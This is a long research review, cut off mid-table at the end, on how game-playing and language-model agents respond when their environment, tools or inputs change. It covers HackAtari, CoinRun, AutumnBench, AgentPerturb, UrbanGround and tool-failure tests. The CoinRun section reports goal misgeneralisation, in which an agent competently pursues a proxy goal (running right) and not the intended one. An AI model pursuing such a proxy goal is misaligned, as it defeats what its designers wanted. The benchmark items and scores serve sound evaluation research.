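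Another remedy is to transform the task in a way that provably preserves its difficulty. If an experimenter rotates a grid maze by 90 degrees, along with the start, goal and moves, every route in the old maze corresponds to one of the same length in the new maze. A planner that treats all directions alike then has the same amount of work. This only works if the rules have the same symmetry. An experimenter can mirror a chess position from left to right if neither side can castle, but can't rotate it by 90 degrees, because pawns only move forwards. Mirroring also works for a platform game, but turning it on its side doesn't, because gravity acts in only one direction.

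Even an exact symmetry only guarantees that the planning is equally hard. When a maze is written out as text, neighbouring squares in a row are next to each other, while neighbouring squares in a column are a whole line apart. A language-model agent may therefore find a rotated grid harder to read.

The experimenter can also compare the difficulty of the two versions by giving both to people and to a planning program that knows the rules. If the program's success rate falls from 95% to 90% while the agent's falls from 90% to 50%, difficulty probably explains little of the agent's drop. Training a fresh agent on the changed version also shows whether that kind of network can learn the new task.

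### How HackAtari changes a game

Atari video games are the most common test bed for reinforcement learning, but the standard software doesn't openly provide their source code. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by overwriting a game's memory while it runs.

In Freeway, the player crosses a road full of moving cars. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, so setting them to zero turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and changing them can make all the cars drive at the same speed. Other versions stop the cars.

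Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles, needed more work. The researchers wanted the computer opponent's paddle to stand still from when it hit the ball until the agent returned it. The game stores the paddle's position in two memory cells, 21 and 50, but immediately overwrites any change to cell 50, so they had to change cell 21. Their program compares the ball's position from one step to the next to tell which way it is moving. While the ball is heading towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to where it was when it hit the ball.

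### Why the Pong agents had looked sound

The opponent in ordinary Pong constantly follows the ball, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents could learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's. When the researchers hid the opponent but left it playing, the agent failed even to catch the ball.

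Researchers had missed this partly because of importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice of action but don't show how the network uses them. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch. But a network that follows the ball and uses the opponent's position to decide where to send it could have much the same map as one that copies the height of the opponent's paddle.

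A perturbation test can tell these two players apart, provided the visual change isn't too large for the network. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls for this in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The experimenters changed the colour of the bricks in one condition, and a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall in another.

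The HackAtari paper provides the best evidence that the changed Pong is not simply harder. It compares agents trained on the original game with agents trained from scratch on the changed one. Both groups were trained with PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy directly. At least three people per game also practised on the original and then played both versions.

| Game and change | PPO: original game | PPO: changed game, trained on the original | PPO: changed game, trained on it | People: original, then changed |
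|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7, −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592, 6,149 |
| Boxing, player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6, −12.8 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7, 22.4 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344, 12,200 |
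| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320, 50,000 |

In Pong, a score of 21 is a perfect win and −21 a complete defeat. The freshly trained agents did as well on the changed game as the original agents had on the original, so the original agents' collapse came from what they had learned. Boxing with one arm seems harder, since people also did worse at it, but the freshly trained agents lost only about 9 points compared with the original game, while the original agents lost 89.

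Removing the dangers from Kangaroo and Donkey Kong made the games easier for people, who did far better, but PPO scored zero even when it trained on the changed versions. Delfosse and colleagues explain that people can now safely reach the end of the level, whereas the agents never received a reward for doing so in training. In Kangaroo, an agent can earn points by punching monkeys. Without the monkeys, an agent that learns by trial and error has no reward to learn from until it happens to complete the climb. The zeros scored by agents trained on the original games are therefore poor evidence that those agents had memorised the games.

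### The larger comparison with people

In 2025, Delfosse and other researchers tested twelve kinds of agent on 17 games, with one to four changes to each game. Six of the agents worked from the screen image and six from some representation of the objects on it. Most of the image-based agents had trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play, and none had trained on the changed versions.

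The human study covered one change in each of 15 games. In all, 160 people completed it, about 11 per game. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15, with a bonus for high scores.

The researchers reported human-normalised scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a professional games tester. PPO's score in Freeway fell from 31 (about 1.05 normalised) to 7.6 (about 0.26) when the cars were stationary. Normalising makes scores comparable across games, but it doesn't correct for a change in difficulty, because the testers played only the original games.

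A second measure compares each version with random play on that same version:

change = [(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|

S and S′ are the player's scores before and after the change, and R and R′ are the corresponding scores for random play. A result of −100% means the player has fallen to the level of random play. PPO lost 85% in Pong and 77% in Freeway by this measure, while people gained 55% and 99%.

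The table gives some of the raw scores. IMPALA is a method designed for training on many machines at once.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 | −20.6 → −20.6 |
| Freeway, all cars stationary | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 | 0 → 0.5 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 | 70 → 0 |
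| Breakout, paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 | 1.3 → 1.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 244 → 202 |

People scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games, and PPO scored lower in 14. *JAXtari* (2026), which presents a new set of editable Atari-style games, cites the study as showing that agents can fail even when a change makes the game easier for people.

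That conclusion is right for some of the games, but the human evidence is weaker than the count of 13 makes it seem. Everyone played the changed version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap in nine of the games, including Pong. In Asterix, people's scores rose from about 1,358 to 20,384, but random play also scored nine times as much as before, so the change must have made points easier to get. Freeway is a much clearer case, because people roughly doubled their score while random play still got almost nothing.

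The people were also beginners. In Pong they lost heavily on both versions, and their average after the change was only about three points better than PPO's. In Boxing they did worse than random play on both versions. Someone with half an hour's practice has few habits to unlearn, so a fairer comparison would use people who had played the original for weeks. They might also get worse for a while after the change. This doesn't affect the Pong result, which depends on the freshly trained agents, but it makes the general contrast between flexible people and rigid networks less certain.

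Overwriting memory to fix one object in place while the rest of the program runs could also create situations that the original game would never produce, and an agent might fail because of an unintended side effect. Freshly trained agents succeed in several changed games, which shows that those games remain playable but doesn't rule out odd details that disturb only an agent trained on the original. In an editable game, an experimenter can change the rule itself instead of overwriting memory.

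### Agents that coped better

IMPALA lost only 10% in Pong and did slightly better in Freeway when the cars stopped. But it wasn't robust in general, as its score fell from 33 to 11 in another version of Freeway, where the cars stop at the edge, and from 94 to −3 in Boxing when the player turned red. IMPALA was also run with different software from the other agents, so the training method may not fully explain its better results.

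Agents that received objects instead of raw images had an obvious advantage when only colours changed. In Boxing with a red player, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, while a version that received object positions as separate layers went from 97 to 96. This version also coped with the lazy Pong opponent, going from 19 to 17, but it dropped from 33 to 19 in Freeway with stationary cars.

Knowing where the objects are doesn't ensure that an agent uses the right ones. One agent received a list of every object's type and position, but its score still fell from 19 to −20 against the lazy Pong opponent. SCoBots, which come from the study that exposed the Pong problem, went from 16 to 17 under the same change. They choose actions using named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and a person can delete any of these. In that study, Delfosse and colleagues corrected the Pong agent by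 removing the opponent's position from the distances it could use, which forced it to rely on the ball.

Researchers still use these changes to test new representations. For example, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 original games and then tests them on HackAtari versions.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

An earlier experiment showed that an agent can keep its skills after a change and still get a low score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then put it in random reachable places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

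Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, since a coin halfway along the level is usually nearer than the end. In training, running right and getting the coin earned exactly the same reward, so the agent had no experience that favoured getting the coin over running right.

The success rate alone would have made this look like partial success. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, an agent that could not see the coin, to measure how often an agent would run into the coin by accident.

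The researchers also tested whether the agent had learned to go to the end wall, since the coin had always been next to it. They made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the basic result and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to seek it anywhere. These agents could evidently learn to find a moved coin, so the original failure came from the spurious cue in their training.

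### Lost skill or a different goal

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent still acts capably after a change but appears to pursue something other than the intended reward. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

Suppose an agent on a grid has always started in one square and walked to a goal in another. If the experimenter moves only the start and the agent gets stuck, it has probably memorised one path. If the experimenter moves only the goal and the agent walks efficiently to the old location, it can still navigate but is going to the wrong place.

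The researchers also quantified this distinction. They compared how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some square with how probable it would be under a mechanical rule with no goal. The probability that the path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for the agent that went to the old location and about 0.07 for the one that got stuck. The researchers admit that the method is impractical in large environments, where the possible goals are hard to list and the computation quickly becomes too large.

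Moving the goal shows what an agent pursues but not whether it plans, because the agent could be following stored responses, like a traveller who follows an arrow posted at every corner.

Sometimes training doesn't settle which goal is right. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to pursue the shape rather than the colour.

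In Pong, the distinction between skill and goal is hard to apply. The agent may have learned to match the opponent's paddle as an end in itself, or it may still pursue the ball and use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. Either would lead to the same misses when the opponent stands still. In Kangaroo, the agent's movements could be more informative. An agent that searches the level for monkeys has kept some skill but lost its source of points, while one that walks into a wall has also lost the skill. Both would score zero, so a tester needs to record the agent's path as well as its score.

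## Do language-model agents notice that something has changed?

An agent that isn't told about a closed bridge has to notice the closure before it can plan another way across. In *MapShift*, Sinha warns that existing tests can mix up memory of the old environment, belief updating after a change, and planning with the updated beliefs. A low score on such a test doesn't show which of the three failed.

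An agent with a good model can also go wrong by trusting something it read earlier. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tests this by altering a passage, letting the agent read it, and immediately restoring the original. The source is then correct again, but the agent's record of its own work still contains the altered text. Better planning won't help unless the agent rereads the source or stops relying on what it read before.

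*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) offers some direct evidence that agents notice a change before adapting to it. Its agent had an added component that raised a flag when recent observations contradicted the agent's model of causes and effects. Every time the agent adapted to a new rule, a flag had come first. After four of the flags, the agent still failed because it misidentified the new rule or ran out of steps. This agent's design relies on the flag, so other agents may not need such an explicit signal.

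### WorldTest and AutumnBench

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a procedure for testing what an agent has learned about an environment without looking inside the agent. The experimenters first tell the agent what type of task to expect, but give no details. The agent then explores without any reward or goal, and can reset the environment as often as it likes. When it decides it has seen enough, the experimenters give it a related task with a stated objective, usually in a modified version of the environment, and score only what it does in that task.

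AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small worlds made of coloured squares on a grid. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate things like plant growth. The agent can press one of four arrow keys, click on a square, or wait. Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129.

In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recorded run with part of the grid covered, then picks the final contents of the covered area from six options. In planning, it must make part of the grid match a target. Both tasks are scored as 1 or 0. In change detection, the agent acts in a world that starts out normal and must identify the step when a rule changed.

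The change counts as happening at the first step where the agent sees something impossible under the old rules. This matters when the world is partly random. In one example world, a bar shows the distance to the nearest treasure with a random error of up to one unit, so a reading off by one is normal, but a reading off by two would mean the rules had changed.

If the change happens at step c, naming step c or the step before it earns 1, and naming any earlier step earns 0. Naming a later step t earns

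score = 1.377 / (1 − x e⁻ˣ) − 1.178, where x = t / c

If the rule changes at step 20, for example, an answer at step 40 scores 0.71 and one at step 100 scores 0.25. The score never falls below about 0.20, however late the answer is, so a false alarm is penalized much more than a long delay.

### A change-detection episode

Warrier and colleagues published the prompts from an episode on a 16-by-16 grid. It goes as follows.

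1. Before exploring, the model reads that one rule will change during the test, that the world will start in its normal state, and that announcing a change too early carries a penalty.
2. The model explores, keeps notes, and moves on to the test when it is ready.
3. It sees the first frame of the test and continues to act, comparing what happens with what it learned.
4. When it thinks a rule has changed, it chooses "I found the change!"
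5. The program lists the frames from the test. The model can look at as many as it wants before submitting the one where it thinks the change occurred.

The list in this episode contains only frames 0, 1 and 2, which suggests the model reported a change after two moves. If the rule changed at frame 2, an answer of frame 1 or 2 would get full marks and an answer of frame 0 would get none. If the change was still several moves away, no answer would score.

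The prompt announces a change, so the model doesn't have to suspect one. But it may have to cause the change, since a particular state or action triggers the new rule. In two of the worlds, a program that acted at random never triggered it within 1,000 steps.

### Scores on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues tested five models from 2025 and later added Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had one attempt at each task.

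| Model | Change detection | Masked-frame prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

The change-detection scores are even weaker than they look, because three of the six models scored below what a program could get without understanding anything. A program that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps triggered the change 80% of the time on average. If it then always named its last frame, it would score at least 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%. The averages don't show whether the three models raised false alarms or never triggered the change.

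Claude Opus 4.6 raised the best overall score from 27.5% to 39.9%, but all the improvement came from the other two tasks. Its change-detection score is slightly below o3's, though with 43 attempts each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 517 participants, recruited online, made a total of 20 attempts at each problem. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score as the human baseline, to represent a person who was seriously trying, and it came to 90.2% overall. On a pass-or-fail task, this baseline gets full marks even if only a quarter of the attempts succeed. The best human attempts clearly beat these models, but the comparison exaggerates the gap between a model and an average participant.

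### Exploration and belief updating

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, the version of the paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, attributes the gap to differences in exploration and belief updating. The evidence about exploration is fairly good. Each world's program contains rules that take effect under certain conditions. While exploring, people triggered 92.5% of these rules at least once, and the five original models triggered 69.3% to 82.5%. Four of the five models also scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules.

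People also used resets differently from the models. They tended to repeat their earlier actions with a small variation, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one action. On a scale where 1 means a near-identical repeat, people averaged 0.64 and the models averaged between 0.19 and 0.36. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also reports that current models explore poorly, and that training them specifically to explore improves their performance on tasks.

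But poor exploration can't fully explain the low scores, because Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the rules and still scored only 9.5% on change detection. Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee a good score either. Warrier and colleagues gave a conventional program an exact copy of every world's rules, and it did worse than the human baseline on all three types of task. It acted at random while looking for changes, so it may often have failed to trigger them.

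The evidence about belief updating comes mainly from reading the models' reasoning. Warrier and colleagues found that models often recognised a contradiction with what they had learned but still based their answers on the old rules. Claude 4 Sonnet's notes on one masked-frame task only partly fit this description, because Claude did revise its beliefs. While exploring, it concluded that a blue square moved only sideways. In the recorded run, the square then moved up and down with no key pressed. Claude noted the difference and explained the new movements first as an oscillation, then as a steady climb. This was one of the worlds with random events, but Claude's notes never mention that possibility, which was the most obvious alternative.

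### Results from newer models

*AdaExploreBench* (2026) asked agents to describe how an environment worked before and after a change. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, they gave identical descriptions both times. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. The agents' descriptions were mostly correct but incomplete, so some of these failures may have begun before the change. For example, an agent that never learned that temperature matters is unlikely to notice when the effect of temperature reverses.

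In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh and Shrivastava (2026) studied agents that work through a computer's command line, testing them on altered versions of tasks they had completed. Each alteration made an assumption behind the agent's success false, such as where a resource was located, but left the task solvable. The agents did substantially worse on the altered tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their strategy. Further training on changes of this kind helped agents handle new ones, which suggests that training can reduce the weakness.

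### AgentPerturb

None of the prompts in *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) include a notice that something has changed. The study altered one of four inputs to an agent: the user's request, the procedures it should follow, the context carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of its tools. Each edit removed information, added irrelevant information or made something incorrect, which gives twelve kinds of edit. The table shows the paper's examples for a programming task.

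| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Omits how long to store temporary data | Adds an earlier, unrelated request | Names the wrong version of the code |
| Procedures | Omit a required approval | Include an obsolete review process | Say to merge code before testing it |
| Carried-over context | Omits an error report needed for diagnosis | Includes discussion of another project | Links a setting to the wrong part of the program |
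| Tool descriptions | Hide a required input | List duplicate names for one tool | Give a tool a name that doesn't work |

These edits mostly corrupt the agent's information about the world rather than change the world itself. A language model proposed the edits, and another checked that each one altered a single input, kept the goal the same and left the task solvable. When essential information was missing, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

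The study used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, whose tasks span several software applications. Each of the ten models attempted every task once without an edit and once with each kind of edit. The table shows some of the scores. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon is pass or fail.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original → altered | Toolathlon, original → altered |
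|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 32.0 → 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 25.0 → 18.4 |

Every model did worse with altered inputs on both sets of tasks. The average score fell by 21.8% of its original value on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Removing information from the user's request lowered scores by far the most on Toolathlon. On APEX-Agents, several kinds of edit lowered scores by similar amounts, with incorrect procedures lowering them slightly more than the others.

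Edits that produced no obvious sign of trouble could be especially harmful. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5.3 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that a missing tool is easy to spot, whereas a tool with a false description still runs without an error message. Each group had only 19 edits, and the two groups involved different tasks, so this evidence is only suggestive.

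### How a missing number became a wrong answer

In one APEX-Agents task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct method takes the buyer's valuation multiple, subtracts the multiple it is paying for the target, and multiplies the difference by the target's earnings. In millions of dollars, that is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6.

Xu and colleagues removed the buyer's multiple from the notes carried over from earlier work, but it still appeared twice in the slides available to the agent. The request also included an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant, a clue that they mattered. The agent dismissed this instruction as irrelevant and searched the slides only for the earnings figure. It answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0, which is the price of the acquisition rather than the value it adds.

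Xu and colleagues also read 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on altered tasks that it had completed in their original form. In 27, the model's output included no mention of a possible problem. Two included a passing doubt, and in one the model identified a problem but gave up without asking the user. None included any suspicion that an instruction, its context or a tool's output had been altered. The most common first mistake, in 13 cases, was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later steps.

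This audit shows how errors spread, but not how often agents notice altered inputs. It leaves out every run in which the model succeeded, including any where it succeeded because it noticed the problem and dealt with it. The model also attempted each version only once, so it might have failed some of these tasks on a second try even without an edit. Only ten of the failures came from APEX-Agents, too few to explain much of a 41-point fall across roughly 300 altered runs.

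### What silence can mean

An agent that doesn't mention a problem may have missed it, noticed it but said nothing, or decided that it didn't matter. The audit can't separate these possibilities because Xu and colleagues counted only doubts that the model had written down.

If agents often noticed altered inputs and investigated them without saying so, they should make more tool calls than on the original tasks. In Xu and colleagues' matched comparisons, the typical altered run had slightly fewer. This is only weak evidence against silent investigation, because an agent can reread information it already has without calling a tool.

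Experimenters can also check what an agent believes at several points. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) did this before an action, after the action but before its result, and after the result, in 100 cases where agents in a simulated household had ignored a new observation. The agents formed a strong but wrong belief as soon as they acted, then kept relying on it after seeing the result. They had therefore failed to update their beliefs, rather than updating them without saying so. Because the researchers selected cases in which agents had ignored an observation, the study doesn't show how common this failure is.

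An agent can report the current state correctly and still not act on that report. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked agents' preferred actions alongside six reports about the current state. In 66 of the 161 cases where an agent switched from the best action to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct.

Asking an agent whether anything has changed can also prompt it to look again, so an experimenter can ask a copy of the run and let the original continue undisturbed. Asking the same question in unaltered runs would show how often the agent raises false alarms. In a separate condition, the experimenter could invite agents to report anything suspicious. If correct reports then rose much more than false alarms, the agents had probably stayed silent earlier partly because they were reluctant to interrupt the task.

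### When an agent should carry on

Some changes don't call for any response. AgentPerturb's redundant edits leave every necessary fact in place, so an agent is right to ignore the extra material. It is also right to ignore a misspelled name whose meaning is obvious, or a closed road far from its route. In a world with random events, an unusual observation may not mean that anything has changed.

A test that rewards every expression of doubt would favour an agent that constantly interrupts its user. A better test would also count false alarms and weigh the disruption of checking against the harm of being wrong. In the acquisition task, asking the user one question would have been a small interruption compared with an error of nearly $3.8 billion.

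## How well do language-model agents replan when a road closes or a tool fails?

An agent that knows about a change still has to find another way to its goal. Researchers have tested this by closing streets in a simulated city, switching off tools, and changing a task after the agent has started it. In several of these tests, the agent receives a plain notice or error message, so if it fails, it is less likely to have missed the change.

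### A road closure in a simulated Hong Kong

The most literal test comes from *UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of Hong Kong based on the city government's 3D maps. The agent sees the street as a pedestrian would, and walls, slopes and buildings limit where it can walk. It can open an overhead map that shows its position and destination, but not a route between them. At each step it takes one action, such as walking for up to two seconds or turning to look around. It has 150 steps to get within 15 metres of its destination.

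In the road-closure task, the agent starts what looks like an ordinary trip, although its instructions warn that a closure may appear later. Partway through, a notice lists the closed stretches of street and tells the agent to open the map and plan a way around them. The notice appears only once, but the closure stays on the map. Each closed stretch is a line joining a few points. The agent fails at once if it crosses a line after the notice, though earlier crossings don't count. It gets no automatic warning that it is crossing one.

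Ju and colleagues tested twelve models. The first four columns below give success rates, and the last gives the share of mid-trip closures the agent respected.

| Model | Short trip, destination in view | Long trip | Closure known from the start | Closure appears mid-trip | Mid-trip closure respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 81.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
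| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 1.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 26.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
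| GLM-5V-Turbo | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 67.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 40.0% |

Each model attempted 30 trips with a mid-trip closure, and two of the 360 attempts succeeded. Human testers completed every trip within the same 150-step limit.

The near-zero success rates are almost no evidence of how well agents handle detours, though. Ju and colleagues didn't report results for the same trips without the closure, and the nearest comparison is the long trips, where no model succeeded more than 5% of the time. An agent that hardly ever finishes a long trip can't do much worse when a street closes. GPT-4's detour scores in CogEval had a milder version of the same problem.

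The last column is more informative. Agents crossed the closed line in 281 of the 360 trips, even though the notice had given its location. They also spent 93% to 98% of their action time on the city's registered pedestrian paths, so they weren't moving at random. Ju and colleagues conclude that agents keep making reasonable local movements after their overall plan is obsolete.

An agent could also cross the closure line without realising it, because it has to match a line on an overhead map to the street in front of it. These models judged directions poorly, scoring between 23% and 58% on four-option questions about orientation, where guessing would score 25%. Respecting the closure doesn't prove that an agent replanned, because an agent that stops walking or goes the wrong way also stays clear of the line. Claude Opus 5 respected the most closures but completed no trips.

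### A successful recovery and a failed one

Two of GPT-5.5's long trips show in more detail how the agent recovered when something blocked its way, though neither trip involved an announced closure.

On one trip, a hedge blocked the direct route. The agent found the official pedestrian ramp, crossed a complicated interchange by footbridge, and continued steadily towards its destination. It recovered from the obstacle but didn't finish the trip.

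On the other trip, the agent tried to cross a road toward where it judged the goal to be, but an obstacle in the middle of the road stopped it. It kept trying to walk forward and never looked for another route.

On both trips, GPT-5.5 had an idea of which way to head, much like the taxi networks with their goal compass. To get past an obstacle, it also had to find a walkable route, which might lead away from the goal for a while. It did this on only one of the trips.

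GPT-5.5 often lost the progress it made. On 98.8% of long trips, it was at some point closer to its destination than when it started, but it finished closer on only 57.5%.

### Switching off a function when a backup exists

Experimenters can control tools more easily than streets. In *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), agents had to answer 830 questions using a library of 4,450 functions, small programs that look things up in databases. The agent searched for functions by describing what it needed, read the documentation for the results, and wrote code to run them.

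The researchers made sure that every question had a backup solution by starting from existing database queries that contain a smaller query. For example, to find which employees earn more than the average, an agent can call one function that answers the question in a single step, or it can use one function to find the average and another to list everyone who earns more than a given amount. The two solutions share no functions, so the researchers can disable whichever solution the agent tries first and leave the other intact. The agent then gets a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

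| Model | Correct without failures | Correct with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

This comparison is much better than the Hong Kong one because the same agents answer the same questions with and without the failure, and they do fairly well without it. Wang and colleagues argue that an ideal agent would score the same in both conditions, and conclude that these models have difficulty forming backup plans.

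But the failure also makes the search harder, because the agent has to find both solutions instead of either one. An agent that always looked for a backup but searched imperfectly would therefore lose points too.

The evidence suggests that difficulty finding the right function accounts for a good part of the drop. Between 53% and 66% of the models' errors came from searches that never found it. When the researchers removed the search tool and listed the three necessary functions in the prompt, failures lowered Qwen 2.5's score only slightly. When they added about 80 irrelevant functions to the list, its score with failures fell below 40%. Qwen could evidently switch to a backup when it had few functions to choose from, but often couldn't pick one out of a long list.

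Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 still lost about a third of their accuracy when a function failed after Wang and colleagues added clarifying details to the questions, so vague questions don't explain the drop. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 generally answered more questions than smaller ones, but they were no more resistant to failures.

The researchers also removed every useful function, so that the right response was to give up. Llama 3.3 often stopped early, whereas Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. All these models are now old. The main results also exclude models that reason at length before answering, partly because of the cost of running them.

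### Four ways for a tool to fail

A tool may be unavailable, but it may also fail once and work on the second try, or return a wrong answer without an error message. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a test called ToolMaze to separate these cases. It has 400 basic tasks built from 270 simulated tools, in areas such as travel, finance and shopping. Each task has one version without a failure and one for each of four kinds of failure, so agents attempt 2,000 versions in total.

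The tasks have four structures, with 100 tasks in each:

- **C1:** a single chain of tools, with no alternatives.
- **C2:** a chain in which one step has a substitute.
- **C3:** a task in which different groups of steps can replace one another.
- **C4:** a longer task with several branches, each of which has alternatives like those in C2 or C3.

The researchers built each network of tools before writing the user's request, so they could list every valid route in advance. In tasks with alternatives, whichever tool the agent tries first in a group fails, and the others keep working. The agent therefore can't avoid the failure by happening to choose a different tool first, and it always has another valid route.

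The kinds of failure differ in whether the tool reports an error and whether the problem lasts.

| | Affects only the first call | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool reports an error**, such as "not found" | Call it again | Use another tool, or stop if there isn't one |
| **The output is wrong but has the right format**, such as a negative stock count | Notice the error and call it again | Notice the error, then use another tool or stop |

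An agent needs to find a detour only when a failure is permanent and an alternative exists. If a failure affects only one call, the agent needs to retry. A wrong output, like an unannounced change to the agent's inputs, first tests whether the agent notices it at all.

### Measuring recovery

Zhu and colleagues report three measures, including a success rate and a recovery rate. The success rate is the share of all tasks completed, including tasks where the right response was to stop. The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent encountered the failure, and is the share of those in which it responded correctly, even if it didn't finish the task.

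The third measure, recovery cost, penalises wasted effort. For a run that met the failure, it is

cost = 1 − s × c* / max(c, c*)

where c is the number of tool calls the agent made from the faulty response to the end, c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and s is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it didn't. An agent that needed four calls and made ten has a cost of 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. An agent that fails has a cost of 1, however few calls it made.

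The average cost is calculated over all runs and counts a run as 0 if the agent never encountered the failure. An agent that breaks down before it reaches the faulty tool therefore looks as efficient as one that recovers perfectly. The recovery rate avoids this problem by leaving those runs out.

### Results from ToolMaze

The researchers used a standard prompt and another that warned that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. The table gives success rates for four of the nine models, first with the standard prompt and then with the warning.

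| Model | No failure | Error, first call only | Error, permanent | Wrong output, first call only | Wrong output, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
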